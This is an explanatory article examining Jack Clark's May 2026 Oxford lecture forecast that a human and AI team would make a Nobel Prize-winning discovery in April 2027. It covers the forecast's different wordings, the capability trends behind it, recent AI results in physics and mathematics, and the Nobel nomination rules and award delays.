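# Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast that humans and AI would make a Nobel Prize-winning discovery within a year

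## What did Jack Clark predict at Oxford?

On 20 May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a public lecture at the University of Oxford that included a list of dated predictions. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026), the published text of the lecture, predicts that people working in a team with an AI system will make a discovery in April 2027, and that this discovery "will subsequently get" a Nobel Prize. Press reports described the prediction as a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year. In an attendee's version, the team wins the prize itself in April 2027. A discovery could therefore satisfy one version of the prediction and fail another.

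Institutions in Sweden and Norway award the Nobel Prizes every year. The three science prizes, in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine, are the obvious ones for a "discovery" to win.

In an October speech, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) recalled starting out two decades ago as a reporter on data centres, becoming obsessed with AI, and leaving journalism in 2016 to join OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to his speaker biography from HAI Lab (2026), he had written for outlets including the technology site The Register and the magazine BusinessWeek, and he became policy director at OpenAI. A few years later he co-founded Anthropic, where he is now Head of Public Benefit and runs the Anthropic Institute, the company's research division on how advanced AI affects society. Since 2016 he has also written Import AI, a weekly newsletter that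 combines summaries of new research papers with a short science-fiction story. It has more than 120,000 readers, according to Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026).

He therefore follows the research closely, and he also has a stake in it. In the October speech he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and someone helping to bring it about. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model, which is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text until it can write, reason and program. Anthropic builds some of the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, which people in the industry call frontier models. An AI agent is such a model working on a task of many steps, with tools such as a code runner or a web browser. Clark told the Oxford audience about a mixed team at Anthropic in which one human researcher chose the initial directions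 for a project and nine agents did the research.

### The lecture and its timeline

Clark made the prediction in the Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture. Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) runs this annual event with the university's Institute for Ethics in AI and the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that trains and funds people who build AI with philosophical questions in mind. His lecture was the second in the series (Institute for Ethics in AI, *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic*, 2026). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the first at the end of 2024. More than 400 people came to hear Clark at the Sohmen Concert Hall. The philosopher Philipp Koralus, who directs the lab, introduced him, and Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute, interviewed him on stage afterwards.

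The organisers advertised Clark's talk, "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not", as being about how people can keep their independence of mind among powerful machines. The abstract contains no dates and does not mention prizes. Clark began with a chart of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 tests into one score for each model. He then described how AI had changed his own life and the work inside Anthropic. He made predictions only in the last part of the talk, where he extended the chart into the future, assuming that progress would continue as companies spent more on computing.

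The Nobel prediction was the second of five. The first was that by November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to matter both for science and for the risk of bioweapons. Clark predicted that in November 2027 companies that run without people would earn tens of millions of dollars, and companies that mix people and AI would earn up to billions. Two-legged robots would begin useful work alongside human tradespeople in April 2028, and in December 2028 AI systems would be able to design their own successors without help. In a parallel list about himself, Clark predicted that he would make large changes to his career in April 2027, mostly after talking them over with an AI system.

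### Three wordings

The Cosmos Institute posted a video of the whole lecture, *Explore the future, or retreat from the present* (2026), and referred anyone who preferred a transcript to Clark's newsletter. Clark noted there that he had lightly edited the talk for reading, and he replaced one section, on the milestones of recent years, with a summary. The sentence the audience heard, and the words on the slide behind him, may therefore have differed a little from the printed version. The printed sentence is better evidence of what he meant in one respect, because he had time to reconsider it and published it under his own name.

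The Guardian reported that Clark predicted in the lecture a Nobel Prize-winning discovery within 12 months. Other outlets repeated this with small changes. Two days after the lecture, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reported that Clark expected a "Nobel Prize-level breakthrough" within a year. Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*, a Romanian report that also credits the Guardian, says he predicted that an AI system would contribute in the next 12 months to a discovery that could deserve the prize.

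The third wording comes from an attendee's blog post, *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026). The attendee describes a final slide with a timeline that had become popular on the social network X, and gives its April 2027 entry as "A joint human/AI team wins a Nobel Prize".

| Version | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, published text | A team makes a discovery that later receives a Nobel Prize | In April 2027 |
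| The Guardian's version, as in TechCentral.ie and Mediafax | A team makes a discovery of Nobel quality | Within 12 months, so by about 20 May 2027 |
| *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* | A team wins a Nobel Prize | April 2027 |

The attendee's version cannot come true, because the committees announce the Nobel Prizes in October, not April. *Nobel Prize announcements 2026* (2026), the official schedule, lists medicine first, on 5 October, physics and chemistry on the next two days, and economics last, on 12 October. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press invitation* gives the same dates for the three prizes the academy awards. The first announcements after April 2027 will come in October 2027.

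The mistake was probably the attendee's, or came from a slide that shortened the prediction. The blog post also condenses other entries, leaving the bioweapons out of the biology prediction. It contains at least one clear error, saying that Clark moved from OpenAI to Stanford. He left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and his link with Stanford was an annual report on AI progress that he helped to found there. An unnamed commenter, presumably Clark, thanks the writer for a thorough and accurate account of "my talk". Even if the commenter is Clark, general praise for a long write-up is weak evidence that he would stand by the word "wins", particularly when his own text has "will subsequently get".

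Clark set a deadline for the discovery, but the word "subsequently" leaves the prize undated. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery, so unless they act unusually fast, nobody will be able to confirm the forecast in April 2027 or even by the end of that year. The press version is easier to judge early, because experts can call a result "Nobel-level" as soon as they have read it. It is also easier to satisfy than Clark's forecast, which requires an actual award, because plenty of work that somebody thinks deserves a Nobel Prize never receives one.

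### April, or any time before it

The 12-month deadline in the press looks like a rounding of Clark's date, April 2027, which begins a little over ten months after the lecture and ends a little over eleven months after it. TechCentral.ie also rounded the other predictions, giving November 2027 as "within 18 months" and April 2028 as "within two years". So there is no reason to think that Clark gave a second, looser deadline from the stage. But a discovery in the first 20 days of May 2027 would meet only the press deadline.

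A larger difference is that Clark wrote "in April 2027", while the press wrote "within" a year. Taken literally, Clark's wording covers only discoveries made that month, which would exclude a result from March 2027 or autumn 2026. The press version covers anything after 20 May 2026.

The literal reading is hard to believe. Clark's predictions about the world and about his own life fall on the same five dates: November 2026, April 2027, November 2027, April 2028 and December 2028. Ten unrelated developments would be unlikely to line up this way by chance, so the dates look like checkpoints that he chose first and then filled in. Several entries also describe what will be true by the date, not an event during that month. In April 2028, for example, Clark has "learned an entirely new skill" with an AI tutor, which nobody would take to mean that he starts and finishes in those 30 days.

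Clark wrote "in April 2027", but on that evidence the fairest reading is "by the end of April 2027". He did not say when the period starts. He probably did not mean to count a discovery made before the lecture, so 20 May 2026 is a sensible start date.

### What Clark left undefined

Clark attached no probability to the forecast. He phrased it, like the sentences around it, in the present tense without hedging, which could naturally be read as confidence. Press reports differ on how confident he was. TechCentral.ie's headline calls the breakthrough "possible" within a year, but according to the article beneath it, Clark predicted that it will happen.

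Sixteen days before the lecture, in an issue of the newsletter titled *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he meant an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". In the last entry on the Oxford timeline he made nearly the same claim without a probability, stating that AI systems "are able to" do this in December 2028. He therefore stated flatly in the lecture something he had rated only somewhat more likely than not. The flat wording of the Nobel prediction is likewise a poor guide to how sure he was of it, and he might put its probability above or below 60%.

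He named no field either. The word "discovery" suggests a science prize rather than literature or peace. The economics prize is a borderline case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announces it alongside the Nobel Prizes, but its formal name is the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel, so a strict reader might not count it.

"An AI system" is just as open to interpretation. Most of the lecture was about large language models and agents, but a specialised program that does one scientific job and cannot hold a conversation is an AI system too. Clark also did not specify how much of the work the system must do to count as part of the team.

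The date of discovery also needs a definition, because a discovery rarely has just one. Researchers may see an effect several months before they are convinced it is real. They often then release a preprint, a paper made public before a journal has had it reviewed, and the journal's version can follow a year later. In mathematics and the more mathematical parts of physics, there may be another date, when someone finishes translating a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A result that a team finds in March 2027, posts as a preprint in May and publishes in 2028 would meet an April 2027 deadline only if the discovery is dated to when the team found it.

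Clark did not supply a resolution rule, which careful forecasters fix in advance so that everyone can later agree on whether a forecast came true. The edited transcript of his conversation with McCord, published by the Cosmos Institute, contains no question about the Nobel prediction. Clark did discuss forecasting there, arguing that Britain would be better prepared than any other country if its government employed just 10 to 20 people to work out what happens if the technologists are right. He also admitted that AI companies keep being surprised by their own progress. Anthropic had seen its models' hacking abilities rising and had prepared for it, but its Mythos model still arrived sooner than the company expected. Those remarks fit a timeline that he drew up to make an audience start planning. Rough dates are good enough for that purpose, and a resolution rule would have added little.

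## What was the forecast based on?

Clark made the Nobel prediction in one sentence of the lecture and gave no separate argument for it, so readers have to infer his reasons from the rest of the talk.

Clark argued that AI's recent successes all come from one underlying technology, whose performance grows "somewhat predictably" as developers give it more computing power and data. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for future systems, so he considered some further progress already guaranteed. He illustrated that progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising for years, and he thought the growth was speeding up. He then argued that AI will advance any scientific field in which it can "run an experimental loop", which presumably means proposing something, testing it and using the result to decide what to try next. He expected this to begin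 in a few fields and spread quickly to all of them.

The argument gets weaker as it goes on. More computing power and data have plainly made models better. Committed spending makes further progress likely, although a data centre paid for in May 2026 may not be running by April 2027. The step from better models to scientific discoveries is much weaker. AI could speed up research in every field without helping to make a Nobel Prize-winning discovery by Clark's deadline, because speeding up research can mean anything from analysing data faster to finding a new kind of particle.

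### What the index measures

The research group Epoch AI builds its index from benchmarks, which are standard tests. Not all models are run on the same tests, and a test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI deals with both problems using a method that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

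1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, a rise in the index from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same difficulty but a gentler slope, the same rise lifts it only from 39% to 59%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

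*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On the paper's own scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Some evidence also supports Clark's belief that growth is speeding up. Anthropic estimated that its models had gone from gaining about 15 points a year to between 29 and 67, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. The range is wide because the estimate depends on which model marks the start of the acceleration. The score for Mythos is also uncertain, because too few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it.

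The index is much less useful for predicting discoveries. As Epoch AI points out, a model's score is informative only in comparison with other models' scores. No particular score therefore marks the start of prize-winning work, and the index can't be used to tell when models will overtake the best scientists. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* attempts to add human test-takers, but some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, and the paper calls putting both on a single axis "arguably quite objectionable".

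All the tests also consist of tasks that somebody has already written and knows how to mark, so a model gets no credit for noticing that a question matters. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for biology, chemistry or physics, where the science Nobels go. In Clark's favour, the graph may miss some of the programs most likely to help a laboratory, because a specialised system can have a low score and still be excellent at its one job.

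METR's "time horizon" comes closest to translating capability scores into research terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track this measure closely, and that the trend corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every five months. In his essay on automating AI research, Clark gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach about 84 hours, or two working weeks, by April 2027. If it doubled every two and a half months, it would reach more than three months of full-time work.

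A three-month piece of work could be very valuable to a team close to a major finding, but the horizon measures a task's length, not its importance. Ho and colleagues also call their own extrapolation naive, because it ignores what drives the trend and what might slow it down.

### The evidence in the lecture

Clark's list of milestones, which he condensed for print, begins with AI passing the bar exam in March 2023. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2024, and gold in July 2025. They co-authored new proofs in 2025. Claude Mythos later found previously unknown software flaws.

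The exam and Olympiad results show skill at questions whose answers the examiners already have. The proofs are better evidence, because nobody had them before. Clark's essay describes one by mathematicians at three universities and Google DeepMind, who credited Google's Gemini model with "very substantial input" into finding it. In another project, a team ran a Gemini-based system on around 700 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting to other mathematicians.

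Finding software flaws is more like making a discovery than winning Olympiad medals is. Mythos had to work out where a weakness might be, since nobody could give it the flaw as a set problem. But a flaw is unusually easy to confirm, because a working attack proves it is real without the need to persuade a whole field.

Clark's example of one researcher directing nine agents resembles the team in his forecast. The agents were looking for better ways to supervise AI systems, and they scored higher than a method that people at Anthropic had designed. In the lecture Clark called this kind of team "the new normal", but his essay more cautiously describes a small experiment whose result did not yet carry over to a model in actual use. The agents also had a score to improve, which most scientists working on something really new do not have.

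### A formula for gluons

Two stronger results do not appear in the printed lecture. The earlier one came from theoretical physics in February 2026.

Gluons are particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To find the probability that colliding particles will produce a given set of particles, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude by adding up diagrams of the ways it could happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially as gluons are added, but the total is sometimes simple. A gluon can spin in two directions, called positive and negative helicity. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a one-term formula for the case where two gluons have negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity.

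With only one negative gluon, the usual textbook answer is zero, at least for the simplest diagrams. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and a physicist can normally choose these vectors to be at right angles to one another. Each vector must then pair with a momentum to contribute, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument fails when the gluons line up in a particular way, called half-collinear, because nobody can then make that convenient choice of vectors. This alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a space with two dimensions of time. No particle collider could produce such a collision, so the result is about the structure of the theory.

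Three of the physicists, Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, had suspected for some time that the amplitude was not zero. They worked out the cases by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression already had 32 terms, but could not find a simple rule behind it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that they tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, but Strominger said, "It just fumbled". Then Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, invited him to bring a hard problem to the company. Strominger picked this one because it had resisted serious effort but was easy to state precisely.

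GPT-5.2 Pro made progress in the region where one gluon comes in and all the others go out. For four gluons, the physicists' expression was

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. In that region the model reduced it to

¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

The six-gluon expression simplified in the same way to four brackets. From these cases, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed that the amplitude for n gluons is the product of n − 2 brackets, each half the sum of two signs. Each bracket can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude can only take those values too.

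According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of GPT-5.2 then reasoned for about 12 hours, reached the same formula independently and proved it. The proof shows that nearly all the terms in the step-by-step calculation vanish in this region, and that the one remaining product is the formula in another form. The physicists spent a week reviewing the solution. They checked by hand that it satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also tested it against the soft theorem, which specifies how an amplitude must behave as one gluon's energy approaches zero, and against several symmetry rules.

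The same team then extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). A later paper, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), treats the gluon result as confirming an earlier conjecture.

Clark could easily have cited this, because his company had already reviewed it. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits the model with finding the short formula, after the physicists chose the problem and knew which alignment to look at, drawing partly on 2004 work by Edward Witten and others. Anthropic judged that the physicists' paper would have been interesting even without the formula, since its main finding is that the amplitude is not zero. Guevara and colleagues wrote that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood", which is far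 from a case for a Nobel Prize.

### Points one unit apart

OpenAI (2026) announced the other result on 20 May, the day of the lecture. HAI Lab's *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar* (2026) lists Clark's talk from 15:00 to 16:30, when it was early morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Clark almost certainly wrote the forecast without knowing about the result.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better than an ordinary one, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought the number of pairs could grow no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n increases. Most experts agreed.

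An internal OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model did not calculate δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that a specific value works, which OpenAI gives as 0.014. Although δ is tiny, it stays the same as n grows, so the factor by which the new arrangements beat Erdős's grids grows without limit.

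Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at distance one. These systems form a lattice in many dimensions, and the points on the flat surface come from projecting that lattice onto it. The model still had to show that suitable number systems exist at every size the proof needs. It used a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s, which is well known to number theorists but not to people who study arrangements of points.

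Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that about two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's researchers gave the conjecture to a general-purpose model and asked whether Erdős was right. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems that the company was using to test its models. The model answered with hundreds of pages of reasoning. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) has since translated the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming only two older theorems without proof.

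This is far better evidence for Clark's forecast than anything he cited. Nobody guided the model towards the answer, and Scientific American judged that a top journal would have accepted the proof from a human. Days later, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reported that Anthropic's Mythos could solve it too, often by a different route, though by then the answer was public. So Clark's company already had a model with this ability when he spoke.

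The mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". But Alon and colleagues traced its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier human work, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one, but most had been trying to prove Erdős right. Daniel Litt called the model lucky to have found a case that experts had missed, but guessed that such cases are "not that rare". AI systems have since solved harder problems, which supports his guess.

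### What Clark had said before

The idea behind the forecast predates the lecture. In March 2025 Clark told the news outlet Politico that AI systems with intellectual abilities to "match or exceed Nobel Prize winners" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, able to reason alone for long periods and operate drones or robots. He described this as a notion that "we" have, which suggests a shared view at Anthropic. In a blog post about the interview, titled *Politico*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he made a partial exception for Clark because of the newsletter.

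April 2027 fits that window, and the Oxford forecast may be a more concrete version of the same expectation. But a system as clever as a laureate would not normally be expected to make a prize-winning discovery within months, since most laureates win for one discovery, or one body of work, in a career of several decades. Clark could reply that a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In the lecture, he imagined a world where "everything that used to take ten years now takes a year", but he made that depend on AI systems that improve themselves. He did not expect AI systems to design their own successors until December 2028, so the biggest acceleration would come 20 months too late to help.

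Clark was also more cautious about AI's creativity two weeks earlier, in an essay on automating AI research that HAI Lab set as reading for the lecture. He argued that AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity, because researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", he wrote, but it may not need them to automate that kind of work.

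In science more broadly, Clark saw "very preliminary signs" of progress, mainly in mathematics and computer science and often with people closely involved. He admitted that those two subjects might be exceptions. He also cited Move 37, an unexpected move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in a 2016 match of the board game Go. He counted the lack of a more impressive insight in the ten years since as weak evidence against AI being creative. The unit-distance proof, which came 16 days after the essay, is a good candidate for such an insight.

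The essay and the forecast can both be right. Clark predicted a discovery by humans and AI working together, so the humans could supply the radical idea while the AI does the long calculations or searches. Some prize-winning discoveries may also not need a radical idea.

### From solved problems to discoveries

In the mathematics and physics examples, the AI began with a question that people had already chosen, and people could check its answer within days or weeks. The agents at Anthropic had a score to beat. To make a major discovery, a scientist usually also has to decide what is worth looking for and show that the finding is true and that it matters. In the lecture, Clark gave no example of an AI doing all of this, or of a team of humans and AI doing it with a result close to Nobel quality.

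Anthropic had discussed this gap in February in connection with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose creators had solved them but kept the answers unpublished. OpenAI claimed six correct solutions, although one prompt told the model which technique to try. The test's creators pointed out that most research is about working out what the question is rather than solving well-defined problems. When OpenAI announced the unit-distance proof, it too wrote that people choose the problems that matter.

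The best argument for Clark's forecast is that choosing the question may not be the bottleneck. Researchers in every science can already state important questions, and many of these have been stuck for years at one difficult step. The gluon work shows how a team can get past such a step, since the physicists knew where to look and the model did what they could not. ChatGPT had failed at the same problem less than a year before, so a steady rise in general ability can lead to sudden success on a particular question. The unit-distance proof shows that it can be worth trying a model on many famous problems without knowing in advance which one it will solve. Clark's forecast requires only one success, by any team in any field that the prizes cover.

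The trend is weaker evidence about how quickly a discovery can be confirmed. A proof only has to be checked, but a claim about a disease or a new material needs experiments, and more computing power will not make cells grow faster. Clark acknowledged this in the essay, where he expected AI to face delays when its work depends on slower physical processes, such as drug trials. His forecast partly allows for these delays because its deadline applies only to the discovery. A team could find something in April 2027 and spend years proving it. AI would then need to have helped only with finding it, which is the part that the evidence from mathematics and physics supports best.

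## What makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize?

Clark's forecast comes true only if a discovery later receives a Nobel Prize, so it depends on the people who award the prizes as well as on science. Their rules go back to the 1895 will of Alfred Nobel, a Swedish inventor who left most of his fortune to fund yearly prizes for people who, during the preceding year, had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind".

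The Nobel Foundation, which manages the money, quotes Nobel's will in its statutes and adds more detailed rules. Along with prizes for literature and peace, the will set up a physics prize for a discovery or invention, a chemistry prize for a discovery or improvement, and a physiology or medicine prize for a discovery. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the laureates in physics and chemistry, and the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, chooses those in medicine.

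### Eligible fields

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, which Alfred Nobel left out, or in computer science, which did not exist when he wrote his will. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture can't win a Nobel as pure mathematics, however highly mathematicians rate it. The gluon formula belongs to physics, which has a prize.

The boundary is not completely firm. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for a 1965 mathematical proof that black holes follow from Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 2024 the academy gave the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks, which many people would call computer science. So a proof or an algorithm could fulfil the forecast, but only if it turned out to matter for one of the three sciences.

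It is less clear whether the economics prize counts. Nobel did not mention economics, and Sweden's central bank funds the prize under separate rules, the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prize in economic sciences*. But newspapers treat it as a Nobel Prize. CityNews' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026) includes the economists Robert E. Hall and Michael Woodford alongside the physicist and the chemists. Clark was speaking to a general audience, most of whom would say that an economics laureate has won a Nobel Prize, so refusing to count one would be pedantic. The question will probably never matter, because economists tend to wait even longer for their prize than natural scientists do.

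### Who can win, and for what

The academy or the assembly can split a prize between two pieces of work, but no more than three people can share it, so most large research teams will have only a few members honoured. Clark's wording avoids this problem because he predicted that the discovery would win the prize. His forecast could come true even if the AI system and most of the people who worked with it received no share of the prize.

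The statutes also exclude anyone who dies before the announcement. This matters more as waits grow longer, because a discovery can miss the prize if the people who made it die first. Henri Kagan, one of the 2026 chemistry laureates, was 95 when he won, according to The Straits Times' *Scientists Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai win 2026 Nobel chemistry prize* (2026).

A written work must also be published before it can win, although each awarding body decides what form of publication is enough. If a company kept a discovery secret for commercial reasons, it would have to publish the work before anyone could win a prize for it.

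Importance is much harder to establish. Under the statutes, a work can win only if "experience or expert scrutiny" has shown it to be outstandingly important. This requirement conflicts with Nobel's wish to reward work from the preceding year. The statutes address this by interpreting his will loosely, so that prizes should go to recent achievements or to older ones whose significance has only recently become apparent. Lindahl argued in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes* that the two aims still conflict because original work often meets resistance before other scientists accept it.

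### The earliest possible prize

Scientists cannot apply for a Nobel Prize and must be nominated by someone else. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* gives the right to nominate in physics and chemistry to members of the academy and its committees, previous laureates, professors in the Nordic countries, and selected scientists elsewhere. The committees send out invitations to nominate in September, and nominations must arrive before 1 February. The committees have until the end of September to recommend winners. The academy must decide by the middle of November, though in practice it announces the prizes in early October.

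A discovery made in April 2027 would miss the nomination deadline for that year's prizes, so the earliest it could win is October 2028. A discovery made before February 2027, which the looser reading of Clark's deadline allows, could theoretically win in October 2027, but a qualified scientist would have to recognise its importance and nominate it almost immediately.

### How long laureates wait

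Prizes that quick are rare. Physicists had won within a year of their discovery only four times, according to *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008). One of the fastest was the 1987 prize for superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had published their finding in 1986, and laboratories around the world quickly reproduced it.

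*The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) compares the year of each prize-winning discovery with the year of the award. Waits have grown in all three sciences, most of all in physics:

| Field | Wait of 10 years or less, before 1940 | Wait of over 20 years, before 1940 | Wait of over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 24% | 49% |

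If the recent pattern continues, a discovery made in April 2027 that eventually wins a Nobel Prize will have about an even chance of not yet having won in 2047.

The average delay before a Nobel Prize is shorter over the whole history of the prizes than in recent decades. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) matched the science Nobels to 712 papers and found a mean delay of 18.2 years in physics, 16.0 in chemistry and 16.7 in medicine. The average prize in that collection dates from the early 1970s, so the quick awards of the early twentieth century lower these figures. The average also depends on the starting point. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* counts from the earliest work that each prize honours and gives an average of 20 years.

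These studies cannot include discoveries that have not won yet. Some work from the 2010s will probably win in the 2050s, and its long wait is missing from the data. The true average delay for recent discoveries may therefore be longer than any of the reported averages.

### The 2026 prizes

The three science prizes of October 2026 show why the starting point is so hard to choose.

Francis Halzen won the physics prize for his part in detecting high-energy neutrinos from far outside the solar system. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but very occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus and produces a flash of light. Halzen proposed in 1988 that sensors in the clear ice at the South Pole could record these flashes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). The flashes that matter are so rare that his team needed a cubic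 kilometre of ice, and they finished the detector, IceCube, in 2011. The academy says only that the discovery was published "a few years later", but *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) dates the first detections to 2013.

Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the chemistry prize for work on molecules that exist in two mirror-image forms. Ordinary reactions produce equal amounts of both, but living things use only one form of each amino acid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) credits Kagan with finding in 1986 how to get a larger excess of one form than chemists had thought possible. In 1995 Soai published a reaction that could potentially make only one form, and in 2003 he succeeded. NDTV (2026) reported that, in one example, three rounds of Soai's reaction increased the imbalance between the two forms 630,000 times.

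The Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026) names Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel as winners for optogenetics, a method of controlling nerve cells with light. Hegemann and Nagel had found that light makes a protein from a green alga let charged particles into a cell. The Lasker Foundation's *Karl Deisseroth* dates their reports on two such proteins to 2002 and 2003. According to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), Deisseroth's team put the gene for one of them into rat nerve cells and triggered signals with blue light in 2005, and the method worked in living mice two years later.

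| Prize | Step | Year | Years until the 2026 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Halzen proposes a detector in polar ice | 1988 | 38 |
| Physics | IceCube detects high-energy neutrinos | 2013 | 13 |
| Chemistry | Kagan gets an unexpected excess of one form | 1986 | 40 |
| Chemistry | Soai publishes a promising reaction | 1995 | 31 |
| Chemistry | Soai's reaction makes only one form | 2003 | 23 |
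| Medicine | Hegemann and Nagel report the first light-gated channel | 2002 | 24 |
| Medicine | Deisseroth's team controls nerve cells with light | 2005 | 21 |
| Medicine | The method works in living mice | 2007 | 19 |

Even measured from the last step in each case, the waits for the prize were 13, 23 and 19 years. After waits of the same length, a discovery made in April 2027 would win between 2040 and 2050.

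The physics prize also shows that an idea can come long before the discovery it leads to. Suppose an AI system helps someone think of a new kind of detector in April 2027, and the detector finds its first particle in 2052. Most people would date the discovery to 2052, so Clark's forecast would fail even if both the idea and the detection deserved a prize. The work behind the chemistry and medicine prizes came in stages, and each discovery could reasonably be dated to any of several years.

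### Why the wait has grown

In Scientific American, Yian Yin, who studies science with computational methods at Cornell University, suggested that breakthroughs may be arriving faster than the prizes can reward them. Yin also pointed to "sleeping beauties", works whose importance nobody sees for years or decades. Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize delay* leans towards a different explanation for physics, that groundbreaking discoveries are becoming rarer, so the academy has to look further back to find them.

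These explanations have opposite consequences for discoveries made with AI. If good recent candidates are scarce, a major discovery in 2027 would stand out and might win quickly. If there is a queue, AI will lengthen it by helping scientists discover more. The three science prizes together can honour at most six pieces of work a year, regardless of scientific output, so a discovery that would easily have won in 1990 might then never win.

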